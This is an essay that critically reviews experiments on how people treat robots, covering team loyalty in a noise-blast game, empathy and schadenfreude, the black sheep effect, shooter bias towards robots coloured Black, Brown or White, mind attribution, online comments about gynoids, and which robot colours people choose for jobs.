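Fraune treats the noise as a measure of moral behaviour, because blasting someone with painful noise breaks the principle of not doing harm. Psychologists have long used noise blasts to measure aggression for the same reason. But several features of the game suggest that the blasts reflect loyalty more than concern for how the players feel.

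Because no two players could get the same level, participants had to rank the players. Even someone who wanted to be as gentle as possible had to use eight different levels, from 80 to 115 decibels. If that person slightly preferred their own team, the four teammates would get 80 to 95 decibels and the four opponents 100 to 115, an average gap of 20 decibels. A strong preference could produce the same choices. The effect of 0.589 therefore reflects how consistently participants favored their own team much more than how strongly they cared.

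Participants also doubted that the noise hurt anyone. On a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), their average answer to the question about pain was below the midpoint for every kind of player, including humans. This makes sense, because the noises they heard themselves never went above 100 decibels. If they thought the blasts were annoying rather than painful, then it was only a little unkind to give a human opponent a louder one and only a small favour to spare a robot.

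Participants rated robots about as likely as humans to have felt pain from the noise, and rated NAOs slightly higher than humans. But when asked what each player could experience in general, they rated robots nearly two points below humans. They seem to have accepted what the experimenter said about the robots' hearing without changing their wider view of what a robot can feel.

Participants may also have acted strategically, hoping that a loud blast just before the next round would disrupt the other team's guesses. Retaliation is a less likely motive. The simulated players did give their teammates noise about 0.85 times as loud as they gave opponents, but in one of the earlier experiments, participants gave their own teammates softer noise, at about 0.80 times the opponents' level, before they had heard a blast from anyone else. They were also not trying to impress their teammates, since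 nobody could see who had assigned which noise.

Loyalty of this kind also exists outside the laboratory. Fraune mentions military squads that bonded with their bomb-disposal robots and hesitated to send them into danger. Soldiers could feel loyal to a robot that had served them well without believing that an explosion would hurt it.

The experimenter could help to separate loyalty from concern in this game by telling half of the participants that the robots can't hear. If those participants still gave their robot teammates the softest noise, it couldn't be because they thought the noise would make the robots suffer.

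### Empathy and schadenfreude

Another way to study concern for a robot is to ask people how they feel when something good or bad happens to it. People usually feel more empathy for ingroup members and more schadenfreude, or pleasure at someone else's misfortune, toward outsiders. *Empathy and Schadenfreude in Human–Robot Teams* (de Jong, Hortensius and colleagues, 2021) reports four online experiments that tested whether the same is true when some of the players are robots.

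Participants played a reaction-time game in pairs. They responded as quickly as they could when a black square turned white, and after three attempts the pair with the faster average gained five points while the other pair lost two. The programme fixed the results so that the participant's pair won 60% of the rounds. After each round, participants moved sliders from 0 to 1 to show how good and how bad the outcome for each player made them feel. The researchers counted feeling good about a player's win, or bad about a player's loss, as empathy, and feeling good about a player's loss as schadenfreude.

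The first experiment had no teams and only checked that the game produced such feelings. In the second, 37 people played on teams they believed were all human. They felt much better when their teammate won (0.74) than when their opponents won (0.30). They also felt better when their opponents lost (0.68) than when their teammate lost (0.36).

The last two experiments replaced two of the other three players with robots. The third used Cozmo, a small toy robot with a mechanical look, and analysed data from 87 people. The fourth used NAO and analysed data from 93. Participants watched a short video of the robot and then played three games, each with a different partner, so every other player was at some point a teammate and at some point an opponent. A preference for one particular player therefore can't explain the effect of being on the same team. However, the experimenters told participants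 that they had matched players by their pattern of responses, so teammates may also have seemed similar to them.

Human and robot opponents produced almost identical results. With Cozmo, participants felt 0.35 points better when a human opponent lost than when they lost themselves, and 0.34 points better when a robot opponent lost. With NAO, the difference was 0.42 for both. The researchers had predicted that the bias would be strongest towards humans, weaker towards NAO and weakest towards Cozmo, but they found no consistent sign of this. People who identified more with their team showed more schadenfreude, whether the opponent was human or robot. This fits social identity theory and the results for New York University students in Hackel and colleagues' second experiment.

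De Jong and colleagues conclude that people empathize with a robot teammate as much as with a human one, but the ratings may instead reflect how participants felt about their own wins and losses. In this game, an opponent's loss was always the participant's win, and the fastest tenth of the teams received a £20 bonus. Participants who felt good when the opposing robot lost may only have been pleased to be winning, and those who felt bad when their robot partner lost had just lost too. A participant who was certain that Cozmo has no feelings could have given exactly these ratings. That would also explain why it made so little difference whether the other player was a human or a robot. To measure empathy for the robot itself, researchers would need an outcome that matters to the robot, or seems to, and leaves the participant no better or worse off.

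The experiments didn't measure mind attribution, but one comparison that the researchers hadn't planned in advance is relevant to it. Some participants didn't believe that the other players were robots. Participants favoured their own team whether or not they believed this, but those who did believe it felt less empathy and schadenfreude towards Cozmo and more towards NAO. What people thought they were playing against may therefore have influenced how strongly they felt.

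The two research groups also disagree about where the bias comes from. Fraune attributes it to closeness with the ingroup, because feeling part of a group with a player predicted softer noise only for teammates. de Jong and colleagues attribute it to dislike of the outgroup, because participants felt about the same for their teammates as for themselves, and felt very differently only about their opponents. The second argument is weaker, because in a game where one side's loss is the other's gain, people can feel strongly about their opponents without disliking them.

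### The black sheep effect

People often judge a group member who breaks the group's norms more harshly than an outsider who does the same thing, perhaps because the member reflects badly on the rest of the group. Social psychologists call this the black sheep effect. In one of the studies behind the idea, people rated a teammate who defected to a rival team more negatively than they rated an outsider who defected.

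In *The black sheep effect*, Steain, Stanton and Stevens (2019) tested whether that effect extends to robots. Psychology students at Western Sydney University played a version of the shell game with two NAO robots. A white circle was hidden under one of three cups on a screen, the cups moved around, and the student said where the circle was. The robots could then disagree, and the student could keep or change the answer. The experimenter said that "Psyc Bot" ran on an algorithm from cognitive psychologists at the students' own university and "Eng Bot" on one from engineers at the University of Cape Town. A hidden assistant actually controlled both.

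In the first experiment, 18 students interacted with robots that differed only in this story. When asked at the end to choose a robot for another task, 15 chose Psyc Bot. They also moved their chairs a little closer to it, to 136 centimetres away compared with 150 for Eng Bot. The published p-value for this difference, .028, is for a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test gives about .055. The students were no more likely to take Psyc Bot's advice than Eng Bot's, and didn't rate it as more humanlike.

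In the second experiment, with 72 students, the researchers varied the robots' competence and warmth. A competent robot gave the right answer 90% of the time and an incompetent one 70%. A warm robot leaned towards the student, looked at them, and kept its head up and its arms open, while a cold one leaned back, crossed its arms and looked away. Warmth made no difference.

Competence affected how students responded to the two robots differently. They rated an incompetent Psyc Bot as less humanlike, intelligent, trustworthy and warm than Eng Bot, and kept further away from it. When Psyc Bot was competent, the ratings favoured it. Steain and colleagues concluded that this was a black sheep effect. Psyc Bot also seemed slightly more humanlike overall (3.38 against 3.25 on a five-point scale, p = .024), which resembles the results for Armin and Arman. The humanlikeness questionnaire is only partly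 about mind, because it also covers whether a robot seems natural and moves smoothly.

One problem with the conclusion is that students never learned which answers were correct. As Steain and colleagues acknowledge, an incompetent robot was one that disagreed with the students more often, so they may have been punishing dissent. Dissent can still cause a black sheep effect, but that wouldn't show that students judged a robot from their own university more harshly for being bad at the game.

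The second problem is more serious. According to the researchers' list of conditions, the two robots always had opposite levels of competence, so whenever Psyc Bot disagreed a lot, Eng Bot disagreed only a little. Students in those sessions sat closer to Eng Bot (about 134 centimetres) than to Psyc Bot (about 151), but they may simply have preferred the more agreeable robot. A black sheep effect means that people judge a bad ingroup member more harshly than an equally bad outsider, and no student in this experiment met two equally bad robots. The same problem may affect the questionnaire results.

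The students' behaviour during the game suggests the opposite. They were less likely to change their answer for an incompetent Eng Bot than for a competent one, but their trust in Psyc Bot didn't depend on its competence. On this measure, the ingroup robot could make mistakes, or at least argue, without losing influence. Students who rated Psyc Bot as less trustworthy when it kept disagreeing still took its advice.

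The researchers didn't measure how attached the students were to their university or to psychology. That measure would have been the most useful evidence, because under social identity theory the students who cared most about the group should have been the most offended by its deviant robot.

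## Reaction-time experiments with robots coloured Black, Brown or White

Players in the noise-blast game had time to think about who should get the loudest noise, and students rating Armin or Arman could choose answers that made them look fair. Such deliberate answers are a bigger problem in research on race, because few people want to seem racist, even on a questionnaire. Kumar Yogeeswaran, a social psychologist at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, describes the problem in *Robots and Racism* (2019), a podcast episode by his colleague Christoph Bartneck, a robotics researcher. Americans told researchers they would treat everyone fairly, while health, housing and hiring remained unequal. Psychologists therefore turned to indirect measures such as reaction times, which Kuchenbrandt and colleagues also used with NAO.

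### The shooter task

In 2002, Joshua Correll and his colleagues introduced the shooter task, a widely used reaction-time test. According to Yogeeswaran, they developed it after New York police officers killed Amadou Diallo, a Black immigrant. When Diallo reached for his wallet to show identification, the officers mistook it for a gun and fired about 40 shots.

*The influence of stereotypes on decisions to shoot* (Correll et al., 2007) describes a videogame in which participants play a police officer. Black and White men appear on the screen, holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a wallet, a phone or a soda can. Participants have less than a second to press one key to shoot or another to hold fire.

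In the 2002 experiments, American participants shot armed Black men more quickly than armed White men, and held fire more quickly on unarmed White men than on unarmed Black men. This pattern, called shooter bias, is a statistical interaction between race and object, meaning that the effect of a man's race depends on what he is holding. Researchers look for the interaction because an overall difference in response times to Black and White men could have a more ordinary cause. If darker figures were harder to see, for example, people would respond more slowly to Black men whether they were armed or not. *Robots Can Be More Than Black And White* (Addison, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2019) cites a meta-analysis of 42 studies that supports the general pattern.

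Black and White Americans showed about the same bias against Black men in the shooting task, which is hard to explain as ingroup bias. If participants were favouring their own group, Black participants should be quicker to shoot White men. The shared bias more likely comes from a stereotype that both groups know, which links Black men with violence. A robot version of the task may therefore show that people apply a stereotype to robots without showing that they prefer robots from their own group.

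Researchers also disagree about how well the task predicts what police officers do. Yogeeswaran says police and SWAT officers who took the test were slightly less biased than the general public. *Pleskac, Cesario, Johnson, & Gagnon (2025) find Evidence of Racial Bias* (2025), a Replication Index critique of research that found little racial disparity in police shootings, cites the same researchers' earlier simulator data. Officers were about 1.5 times as likely to mistakenly shoot an unarmed, non-threatening Black suspect as a White one. The confidence interval ran from about 1.0, which would mean no difference, to 2.0.

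### NAO robots in the shooter task

In *Robots and racism* (2018), Bartneck, Yogeeswaran and colleagues asked whether people would show the same bias towards robots. The study had 163 participants, according to Fleming's *Do we judge robots on their colour?* (2019). All of them lived in the United States and took part online.

Half of the images were the photographs of men from the 2002 experiments. The other half showed a NAO robot that the researchers had recoloured with skin tones from a photograph of women of different races, so the "White" robot was the colour of light human skin rather than NAO's usual white plastic. The researchers called the robots racialized, meaning that their colour leads viewers to assign them a race. They edited the robots into the backgrounds with a gun or a harmless object, and measured participants' response times and errors.

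Ackerman (2018), in *Humans Show Racial Bias Towards Robots of Different Colors*, interviewed Bartneck about the results. Participants were quicker to shoot an armed Black target than an armed White one, and quicker to hold fire on an unarmed White target than on an unarmed Black one. Both differences appeared for human and robot targets. Bartneck regarded this as racism towards Black people that extends automatically to robots racialized as Black.

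Some press reports went further than the researchers did. Fleming wrote that participants shot unarmed Black robots more often than unarmed White ones, and The Next Web's *Scientists determine 'shooter bias' extends to black robots* (2018) reported that people were more likely to shoot Black robots. In their abstract, the researchers attribute the bias to reaction times, and Bartneck described differences in speed in the interview. People who shoot faster don't necessarily shoot the wrong target more often, and the later experiments found no racial difference in accuracy.

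Bartneck told Ackerman that nine reviewers assessed the paper and that some accused the researchers of sensationalism. He said the reviewers objected to terms such as "Caucasian" and "color" but never questioned the method or the statistics. Other researchers questioned the method within months.

### Did the researchers prime the bias?

Priming means exposing people to an idea that then influences how they respond to something else. In *Does Removing Stereotype Priming Remove Bias?*, Ogunyale, Bryant and Howard (2018) argued that Bartneck's team had primed its participants. Before the game, participants had classified the robots by race and answered questions about their attitudes to Black and White Americans and the stereotypes they associated with each group. Answering such questions may lead people to treat a robot's colour as a race when they otherwise would not.

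Bartneck told Ackerman that race never came up during the main part of the study, but that doesn't answer the objection, because the questions came beforehand. In 2019, Addison and colleagues repeated the criticism about the order of the questions. They also raised the concern that participants, who saw Black and White men in the same game as the robots, might have carried a response to the men over to robots of a similar colour. He, Zhang and Barfield (2025) found in *From Human Bias to Robot Choice* that showing participants human professionals of a particular race can influence their choices about robots.

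Ogunyale and colleagues recruited 198 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each person watched videos of either a black or a white Darwin-Mini, a humanoid robot less than a foot tall, as it moved in ways meant to look happy, angry or neutral. They named the emotion and rated its intensity from 1 to 5.

Participants recognized the happy movements equally often in the two robots (about 50% of the time). They recognized the angry ones 64% of the time in the black robot and 59% in the white one. They also rated the black robot's anger as slightly more intense (4.17 against 4.01, p = .10). The researchers concluded that, without stereotype priming, people judge robots by their actions.

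The experiment can't support that conclusion because it had no primed group for comparison, so we can't tell whether the absence of priming removed a bias or whether this task would have shown none anyway. Recognizing happiness in a tiny dancing robot is also very different from deciding whether a figure is holding a gun. The small differences in the anger results lean towards the stereotype of Black people as angry, but they could easily be chance. Participants also reported their own ethnicity before they watched the videos, so the experiment still began with a question about race.

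### The task without race questions or humans

Addison and colleagues answered the criticism with Experiment A. They removed the human images, so participants saw only Black and White NAO robots, and moved the questions about the robots' race to the end. They recruited 113 Americans on Mechanical Turk and excluded those with accuracy below 80%, which left 106.

Each trial began with a fixation mark and one to four empty backgrounds. The robot then appeared for 850 milliseconds, holding a gun, a remote control, a candy bar or a soda can. After 20 practice trials, participants completed two blocks of 64 trials, and the best performers earned a bonus for speed and accuracy.

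The interaction between colour and object appeared again in reaction times (F(1, 105) = 7.43, p = .008, η² = .066). Participants took longer to hold fire on an unarmed Black robot than on an unarmed White one, by 5 milliseconds in the first block and 8 in the second, or about 1% of their response time. Colour did not significantly affect how quickly they shot armed robots (p = .89). The interaction was not significant for accuracy (p = .736), so participants didn't mistakenly shoot unarmed Black robots more often.

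Experiment A is the strongest evidence that people can show shooter bias towards robots when no humans are shown. But it found only one of the two effects that Bartneck reported in 2018. It did not find that participants were quicker to shoot armed Black robots. Priming, the human images or chance could explain the difference.

Addison and colleagues went too far in claiming to have eliminated priming as a factor. They showed that the bias can appear without participants first rating Black and White Americans, but those ratings could still have made it stronger in 2018. Their participants also reported their own race, age, gender, nationality and religion before they played. This is a much weaker prompt than rating Black Americans, but the researchers had said they removed every question about race from the start of the experiment.

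Researchers could settle the matter by randomly assigning people to answer the race questions either before or after the same shooter task and comparing the size of the bias in the two groups. Neither side ran this experiment. Ogunyale and colleagues planned to add a primed group to their emotion study.

### Adding Brown robots

In Experiment B, Addison and colleagues added a Brown robot, with a skin tone taken from an Indian woman in the same photograph. They also used two more types of robot: InMoov, a humanoid that hobbyists can 3D-print, and Robosapien, a toy. Each participant saw only one type, in all three colours. The researchers analysed data from 312 of the 340 Americans they recruited.

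The researchers found no significant interaction between colour and object for reaction times (F(2, 618) = 2.66, p = .073) or accuracy (p = .619). They suggested that making robots more diverse might reduce racial bias towards them. Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?* later reported that the bias disappeared once the researchers introduced a Brown robot, and commented that the world was harder to sort when it wasn't binary.

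The average reaction times are less clear-cut. The table shows how many milliseconds longer participants took to respond to a Black robot than to a White one. Shooter bias would produce a negative number in the first column and a positive number in the second.

| Robot | Delay in shooting when armed | Delay in holding fire when unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| NAO, Experiment A, first block | −1 | 5 |
| NAO, Experiment A, second block | 1 | 8 |
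| NAO, Experiment B | −1 | −3 |
| InMoov, Experiment B | 10 | 0 |
| Robosapien, Experiment B | 2 | 9 |

Participants who played with Robosapien did show a bias. They took 9 milliseconds longer to hold fire on the unarmed Black version than on the White one, and 12 milliseconds longer than on the Brown one (p < .001). This delay was slightly longer than in Experiment A, and it occurred with a Brown robot in the game. Addison and colleagues reported this result in a footnote, but concluded that the bias towards Black robots disappeared whichever type of robot people encountered. With InMoov, participants were 10 milliseconds slower to shoot the armed Black robot than the White one, which is the opposite of shooter bias, but the difference was not significant.

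The researchers never compared the two experiments directly, so their different results don't establish that the bias really differed. The fairest comparison is between the people who saw NAO in each experiment. In Experiment A, each of the 106 participants saw every combination of colour and object 32 times. In Experiment B, about 100 people saw NAO, and they saw each combination 10 times. If their responses varied from trial to trial about as much as in Experiment A, the smaller number of trials left roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a bias of the same size.

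Addison and colleagues thought they had ruled out the number of trials as an explanation, because the bias in Experiment A was about the same in both blocks. That finding concerns fatigue, but having fewer trials also makes each person's average less precise, which is a serious problem when the effect is only a few milliseconds.

The experiments also differed in the number of backgrounds (16 in Experiment A, five in Experiment B) and the average age of participants (38 in A, 29 in B). The researchers took new photographs of the robots for Experiment B, so even the NAO images may not have been the same. Any of these differences might have changed the result. To test the effect of diversity, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a two-colour or a three-colour version of the game, with the same images and enough trials in each.

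Research with humans also gives little reason to expect that adding a third group would remove the bias. Addison and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Sadler and others that included Latino and Asian men as well as Black and White men. Participants still showed a strong bias against Black men.

### The race that viewers saw in the robots

After the 2018 experiment, Bartneck's team asked a separate group of people online to choose the race of each robot from a list that included "Does not apply". Only 11.3% chose that option for the Black robot and 7.5% for the White one. Bartneck was surprised, because "Does not apply" was the first option on the list. He conceded to Ackerman that asking for a robot's race suggests it might have one.

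Addison and colleagues asked a similar question at the end of both experiments, always about NAO, even if the participant had just played with a different robot.

| Answer | Experiment A | Experiment B |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned the robots a race | 86% | 75% |
| Saw the White robot as White | 65% | 66% |
| Saw the Black robot as Black | 47% | 28% |
| Saw the Black robot as Latino | 21% | 22% |
| Saw the Brown robot as Latino | (no Brown robot) | 29% |

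Most people assigned the robots a race, but they often disagreed about which one. More than half of the participants in Experiment A and nearly three-quarters in Experiment B didn't call the Black robot Black. "A robot racialized as Black" therefore describes the researchers' colour scheme more than what most viewers said they saw. People might still associate a dark robot with Black Americans without choosing that label, and Addison and colleagues suggested detecting this by tracking people's mouse movements as they choose a race.

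The drop from 47% to 28% may also explain why the bias was absent with NAO in Experiment B. If fewer people saw the Black robot as Black, fewer would have applied a stereotype about Black people to it. Participants would then have been as prejudiced as before but less sure whom the robot resembled.

Yogeeswaran offered several other explanations in the podcast. People may have judged the Black robot by comparison with the Brown one. The Brown robot may have brought to mind conflicting stereotypes, since Americans tend to associate violence with Mexicans more than with Indians. Or seeing several colours may have made group membership less relevant. This last explanation would support making robots more diverse. He thought more work was needed to decide between them.

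### Colour, threat and mind

Shooter bias towards robots could also come from colour and have little to do with race. A soda can or candy bar may be harder to make out in a dark hand than in a light one, while a dark gun may be affected differently, which could produce an interaction between colour and object without any stereotype. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who co-authored the 2018 paper, asks for controls for colour in *Do robots have race?* (2019). He points out that any object close in colour to human skin might change how people behave. Addison and colleagues suggested testing robots in true black, true white, blue, green and red.

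Sparrow argues that a robot has a race if people treat it as though it does, so whether robots have race is partly an empirical question. He calls the priming objection "slightly misplaced" because researchers also want to know about people's conscious attitudes, which they can learn only by asking. This is a fair defence of asking people which race a robot is, but it doesn't cover the reaction-time results, which are useful because they are supposed to reveal something people haven't been led to think about.

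Sparrow also doubts that experiments on Mechanical Turk can predict how people will treat real robots, and recommends testing robots where people will use them. Lionel Obadia, an anthropologist who observes people interacting with robots in Europe and Asia, told Scientific American that race had not been a significant factor in his fieldwork. He doubts that American findings apply elsewhere. All the participants in the 2018 experiment and in Experiments A and B were in the United States, where the stereotype linking Black men with violence is well known.

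Yogeeswaran said in 2019 that the results seemed fairly robust, but he and Bartneck worked on all three experiments, so a replication by another team would be more convincing. In the abstract of a later talk, *Robots and Racism Revisited*, Bartneck promises new insights from the shooter task but gives no results. He has also become more cautious. He once complained that reviewers accused him of sensationalism, but later warned against it in Scientific American. "Not everything is about race," he said, adding that nobody cares about the colour of a washing machine.

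None of the three experiments measured whether people saw less mind in a Black robot than in a White one. The shooter task measures how strongly people associate a colour with danger. Someone can hesitate a few extra milliseconds over an unarmed Black robot while believing that no robot can think or feel. Addison and colleagues came closest to asking about mind in Experiment B, with a short questionnaire on how humanlike the robots seemed. The answers can't show whether colour made a difference, because participants rated each type of robot rather than each colour. They also rated all three types as about equally humanlike, so the researchers couldn't test whether people show more bias towards more humanlike robots.

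People who see a robot as dangerous could even see more mind in it, since feeling threatened went with seeing more mind for the partisans in Hackel and colleagues' study. If threat works the same way with robots, people who hesitate over an unarmed Black robot might credit it with more ability to plan and perhaps less ability to feel pain. Researchers could test this by asking participants after the game about the agency and experience of each colour of robot.

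## Ratings, choices and online comments about racialized robots

### Mind ratings from White Americans

In *'It don't matter if you're Black or White'?*, Eyssel and Loughnan (2013) had 61 White Americans rate a robot's mind, in terms of its agency and experience. Some participants rated a robot that resembled their own racial group, and the others rated one that resembled an outgroup. The researchers also measured how far participants endorsed anti-Black prejudice, the kind of information that Jarrett had found missing from the Armin and Arman experiment.

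Eyssel and Loughnan expected participants to see more mind in the ingroup robot, especially if they were prejudiced. The robot's apparent race had no significant effect overall. If anything, participants attributed more agency and experience to the outgroup robot. Prejudice made no overall difference either, but as predicted, the more prejudiced participants were, the more mind they saw in the ingroup robot relative to the outgroup one.

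If participants on average attributed more mind to the outgroup robot, and prejudiced people leaned that way less than others, then the less prejudiced people must have attributed more mind to the outgroup robot than to the ingroup one, rather than equal amounts. They may have been trying to be fair, which is easy to do on a questionnaire. They may also have been stricter in judging a robot that resembled their own group, as the Indian students in Krumhuber and colleagues' study were with artificial faces, but that wouldn't explain why prejudice mattered.

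The result differs from those of the German experiments, where a name or an arbitrary group was enough to raise mind ratings. People can read a robot's group from a label, but they have to infer it from colour, and the participants in Addison and colleagues' experiments often disagreed about a robot's race. White Americans may also be more careful about race than German students were about a Turkish name.

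A prejudice questionnaire measures hostility to an outgroup, not attachment to one's own group. The interaction is therefore better evidence for an effect of racism on how much mind people see in a robot than for an effect of ingroup loyalty. As with Armin and Arman, ratings from the other group, here Black Americans, would have helped to separate these two explanations.

With about 30 people rating each robot, the experiment could reliably detect an overall effect only if it was larger than about 0.7 standard deviations. Detecting an interaction takes even more data. If the researchers had compared the more prejudiced half of the sample with the less prejudiced half, the two halves' preferences would have had to differ by about 1.5 standard deviations for the experiment to detect the difference reliably. Eyssel and Loughnan predicted the interaction in advance, which counts in its favour,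 but it needs a much larger replication.

### Comments on Bina48, Nadine and Yangyang

In *Robots Racialized in the Likeness of Marginalized Social Identities*, Strait, Sánchez Ramos and colleagues (2018) studied YouTube comments on videos of three gynoids, which are very lifelike robots that look like women. Bina48 looks Black, Nadine looks White and Yangyang looks Asian. Because the researchers didn't prompt the comments, the study avoids the priming problem that Ogunyale and colleagues had raised about the shooter task.

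The researchers knew of only one lifelike robot that looked Black, Bina48, and only one that looked Brown, a male robot called Ibn Sina. They used only female robots to keep gender constant. In their earlier study of 2,000 comments about 24 robots, more than 40% of the comments about gynoids were abusive.

The researchers discarded comments that were duplicates, unintelligible, off-topic or not in English, and merged consecutive comments by the same person. This left 328 of the original 535. Six assistants who didn't know the hypothesis then coded each comment as positive, neutral or negative, and as dehumanizing or not. A comment was dehumanizing if it did any of the following:

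- sexualized the robot or was sexist about it
- drew on a racial stereotype
- was verbally hostile or described physical violence

The assistants agreed closely. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect, was .86 for tone and .83 for dehumanization.

The researchers also coded 349 comments on videos of three famous women chosen to match the robots' apparent race and age. Tone scores run from −1 (all negative) to 1 (all positive).

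| Apparent race | Robot | Average tone | Dehumanizing comments about the robot | Woman | Dehumanizing comments about the woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Bina48 | −.66 | 42% | Beyoncé Knowles | 11% |
| Asian | Yangyang | −.37 | 36% | Liu Wen | 17% |
| White | Nadine | −.38 | 18% | Cameron Diaz | 13% |

Bina48 and Yangyang each drew dehumanizing comments at about twice the rate Nadine did. Comments about Bina48 were also more negative than those about Nadine, but comments about Yangyang were not. Many commenters were both cheerful and crude. One called Yangyang cool and then asked whether people could have sex with it.

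The way comments were coded could explain some of this difference. Any comment that drew on a racial stereotype counted as dehumanizing, and commenters have fewer such stereotypes to use against a robot that looks White. Strait and colleagues reported one rate for all dehumanizing comments, so the number of sexual or violent comments might have differed less between the robots than that rate suggests.

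The study also represented each race with a single robot in a single video. Bina48 is only a talking head, as Sparrow mentions in *Do robots have race?*, and a head without a body may disturb viewers whatever its colour. The videos also differed in length, running for just over one minute for Nadine, two for Bina48 and four for Yangyang. Commenters read and imitate each other, so one crude joke can lead to several more. The significance tests treat the comments as independent, but in effect the study compared three videos.

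Strait and colleagues concluded that people dehumanize robots more readily than they dehumanize other people. They reported that all three gaps between a robot and the matching woman were significant at the 1% level. A standard comparison using the published rates gives the same result for Bina48, but p-values of about .03 for Yangyang and .27 for Nadine. Nadine, the robot that looked White, may therefore have been treated no worse than the White woman. As the researchers acknowledge, celebrities also attract fans, who write kinder comments than strangers do.

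The comments are weak evidence of how people see robots' minds. Strait and colleagues note that a machine can't strictly be dehumanized, because it isn't human. They argue that people humanize robots automatically and can then deny them that humanity. But a commenter can insult Bina48 without forming any opinion about whether it thinks or feels, and someone who threatens to hurt a robot may be imagining that it can suffer. The commenters' race was also unknown, so the study can't show whether people were harsher towards a robot from an outgroup.

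### Studies that found little effect of race

*A Kind Apart* (Banks and Koban, 2022) tested whether people apply human stereotypes about race and sex to a humanoid robot. According to Scientific American, dark or light skin tones and stereotypically male or female traits had "scant influence". Participants seemed to stereotype the robot as a robot, a member of the category "nonhuman agent".

That explanation fits the German card game, where MAIK and MALIK both received mind ratings close to the bottom of the scale. If people first decide that something is a machine and assume that machines don't feel much, its race or nationality can't change their ratings much. The explanation also fits Ogunyale and colleagues' emotion study, which found no significant effect of colour.

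A small average effect may mean that people hardly respond to a robot's colour, though, or that they respond in opposite directions that cancel out. Without their prejudice questionnaire, Eyssel and Loughnan would have reported only that a robot's apparent race made no significant difference to perceived mind. Banks and Koban's result is also about stereotypes, which can concern a robot's character or abilities rather than whether it has feelings.

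The anthropologist Lionel Obadia, who saw little sign of race in his fieldwork, doubts that findings transfer "from images to embodied robots". The Stockholm experiments on nationality partly support his doubt, because the stereotypes faded once people interacted with the robot.

Fieldwork can show how people respond to dark robots only where there are dark robots, and these are rare. Sparrow counted the colours of 125 humanoid robots in the Anthropomorphic Robot Database, a catalogue of photographs of robots from around the world. Only three were mainly black or brown. If the robots Obadia observed had a similar mix of colours, he would have had few chances to see people treat a dark one differently. An observer may also miss small differences in how people talk to a robot, and can't see how much mind they think it has.

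### Choosing a robot for a job

He and colleagues asked people to choose which robot should do a job. In their first study, 421 Americans saw four workplaces with no people in them: a construction site, a hospital, a home where someone needed tutoring, and a sports field. Black, Latino, White and Asian participants each made up about a quarter of the sample. For each workplace, participants chose from six robots that differed only in colour. Four had skin tones taken from photographs of people's faces, and the other two were silver and teal.

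The table shows how often participants chose each colour.

| Job | Light | Medium | Brown | Dark | Silver or teal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 8.8% | 7.8% | 11.9% | 19.0% | 52.5% |
| Hospital | 27.9% | 15.0% | 7.6% | 4.3% | 45.1% |
| Tutoring | 23.5% | 9.3% | 5.5% | 6.7% | 55.1% |
| Sports | 8.1% | 8.1% | 15.2% | 20.0% | 48.7% |

Participants chose silver or teal robots about half the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Among the skin tones, they preferred light robots for the hospital and tutoring, and dark ones for construction and sports. After adjusting for other differences between participants, the odds of choosing the light robot were 4.4 times as high for the hospital as for construction, and 5.0 times as high for tutoring as for construction.

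Participants did not always choose robots that looked like them. Black participants chose the dark robot for construction more often than any other group did (31.8%), but only 2.9% of them chose it for the hospital, compared with 8.6% of White participants. White participants were the least likely to choose the light robot for the hospital (17.1%), and Asian participants were the most likely (37.9%).

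He and colleagues say that Black participants had a 133% higher preference for dark robots than Asian participants, and take this as a sign that Black participants identified with those robots. But their table shows a 57% increase in the odds, which was not statistically significant. Only White participants had a significant increase in choosing the dark robot, at 119%.

These results complicate an earlier claim by one of the researchers, Barfield, who reported in the 2023 article *You Say Robots Have a Race, Ethnicity, or Gender?* that people are more likely to think of a robot as an ingroup member if it matches their race, ethnicity or gender. Both findings could be true. A person might see a dark robot as part of their group and still choose another one for a hospital, if they have absorbed a stereotype about who works there.

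### Adding a human worker to the scene

In the second study, another 617 Americans saw the same four workplaces, this time with human workers in them. For each participant, two of the scenes had workers who fit a common American stereotype (a Latino construction worker, a White hospital worker, an Asian tutor or a Black athlete). The other two had workers who didn't, such as a White construction worker or a Black tutor. He and colleagues then checked whether participants chose a robot whose skin tone matched the worker's race.

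Scientific American reported that these participants were nearly six times more likely than the first group to choose a matching robot. The number comes from an odds ratio of 5.93, which appears to compare scenes where the worker fitted the stereotype with scenes where the worker didn't, rather than the two groups. An odds ratio also differs from a ratio of probabilities. If 10% of people chose a matching robot after seeing an unexpected worker, an odds ratio of 5.93 would mean that about 40% did so after seeing a stereotypical one, which is four times as many.

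Much of the difference may not come from seeing a worker. In the first study, people already preferred light robots for the hospital, so many would choose one after seeing a White hospital worker even if they ignored the worker. Averaged over the four jobs, participants who saw no workers chose the stereotypical worker's colour 17.3% of the time and the unexpected worker's colour 7.8% of the time, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.5. This isn't directly comparable with the ratio from He and colleagues' model, which estimates the odds for an individual participant and so usually produces larger ratios than group percentages do. The effect of seeing a worker is therefore probably even smaller than the gap between the two ratios suggests.

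Seeing workers who broke the stereotype did little to change people's choices, and sometimes had the opposite effect. Among people who chose a skin-toned robot, a smaller share chose the dark one for tutoring after seeing a Black tutor than after seeing no tutor. The share choosing the brown robot likewise fell after people saw a Latino hospital worker. Whether the participant and the worker were of the same race made no difference (an odds ratio of 1.02), so this result shows no sign of people favouring their own group.

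He and colleagues also report that participants chose any skin-toned robot 91% to 95% less often when they were shown workers. Many participants may have noticed that the study was about race and avoided the issue by choosing silver or teal.

### The reasons people gave

*Why That Robot?* (2026), by the same researchers, examines how participants explained their choices. According to Scientific American, many people said they chose white robots for healthcare because they looked cleaner, and dark ones for construction because they wouldn't show dirt. The magazine also reports that White and Asian participants who chose a robot of their own skin tone tended to say it made them feel calm or that they liked the colour, while Black participants who did so tended to say it looked stronger or more useful.

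The researchers argue that American culture has long denied that people with dark skin are warm, which leaves Black participants to justify choosing a dark robot by its competence. But Black participants chose the dark robot most often for construction and sports, where strength is an obvious reason to give. The groups' reasons might therefore differ partly because they chose matching robots for different jobs.

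Dirt is a sensible reason to prefer one colour over another, but it can't explain all of the participants' choices. Tutoring is hardly dirty work, yet participants chose the light robot as a tutor more than three times as often as the dark one. Practical reasons and stereotypes can also support the same choice, so participants may have honestly given the practical reason without noticing the stereotype.

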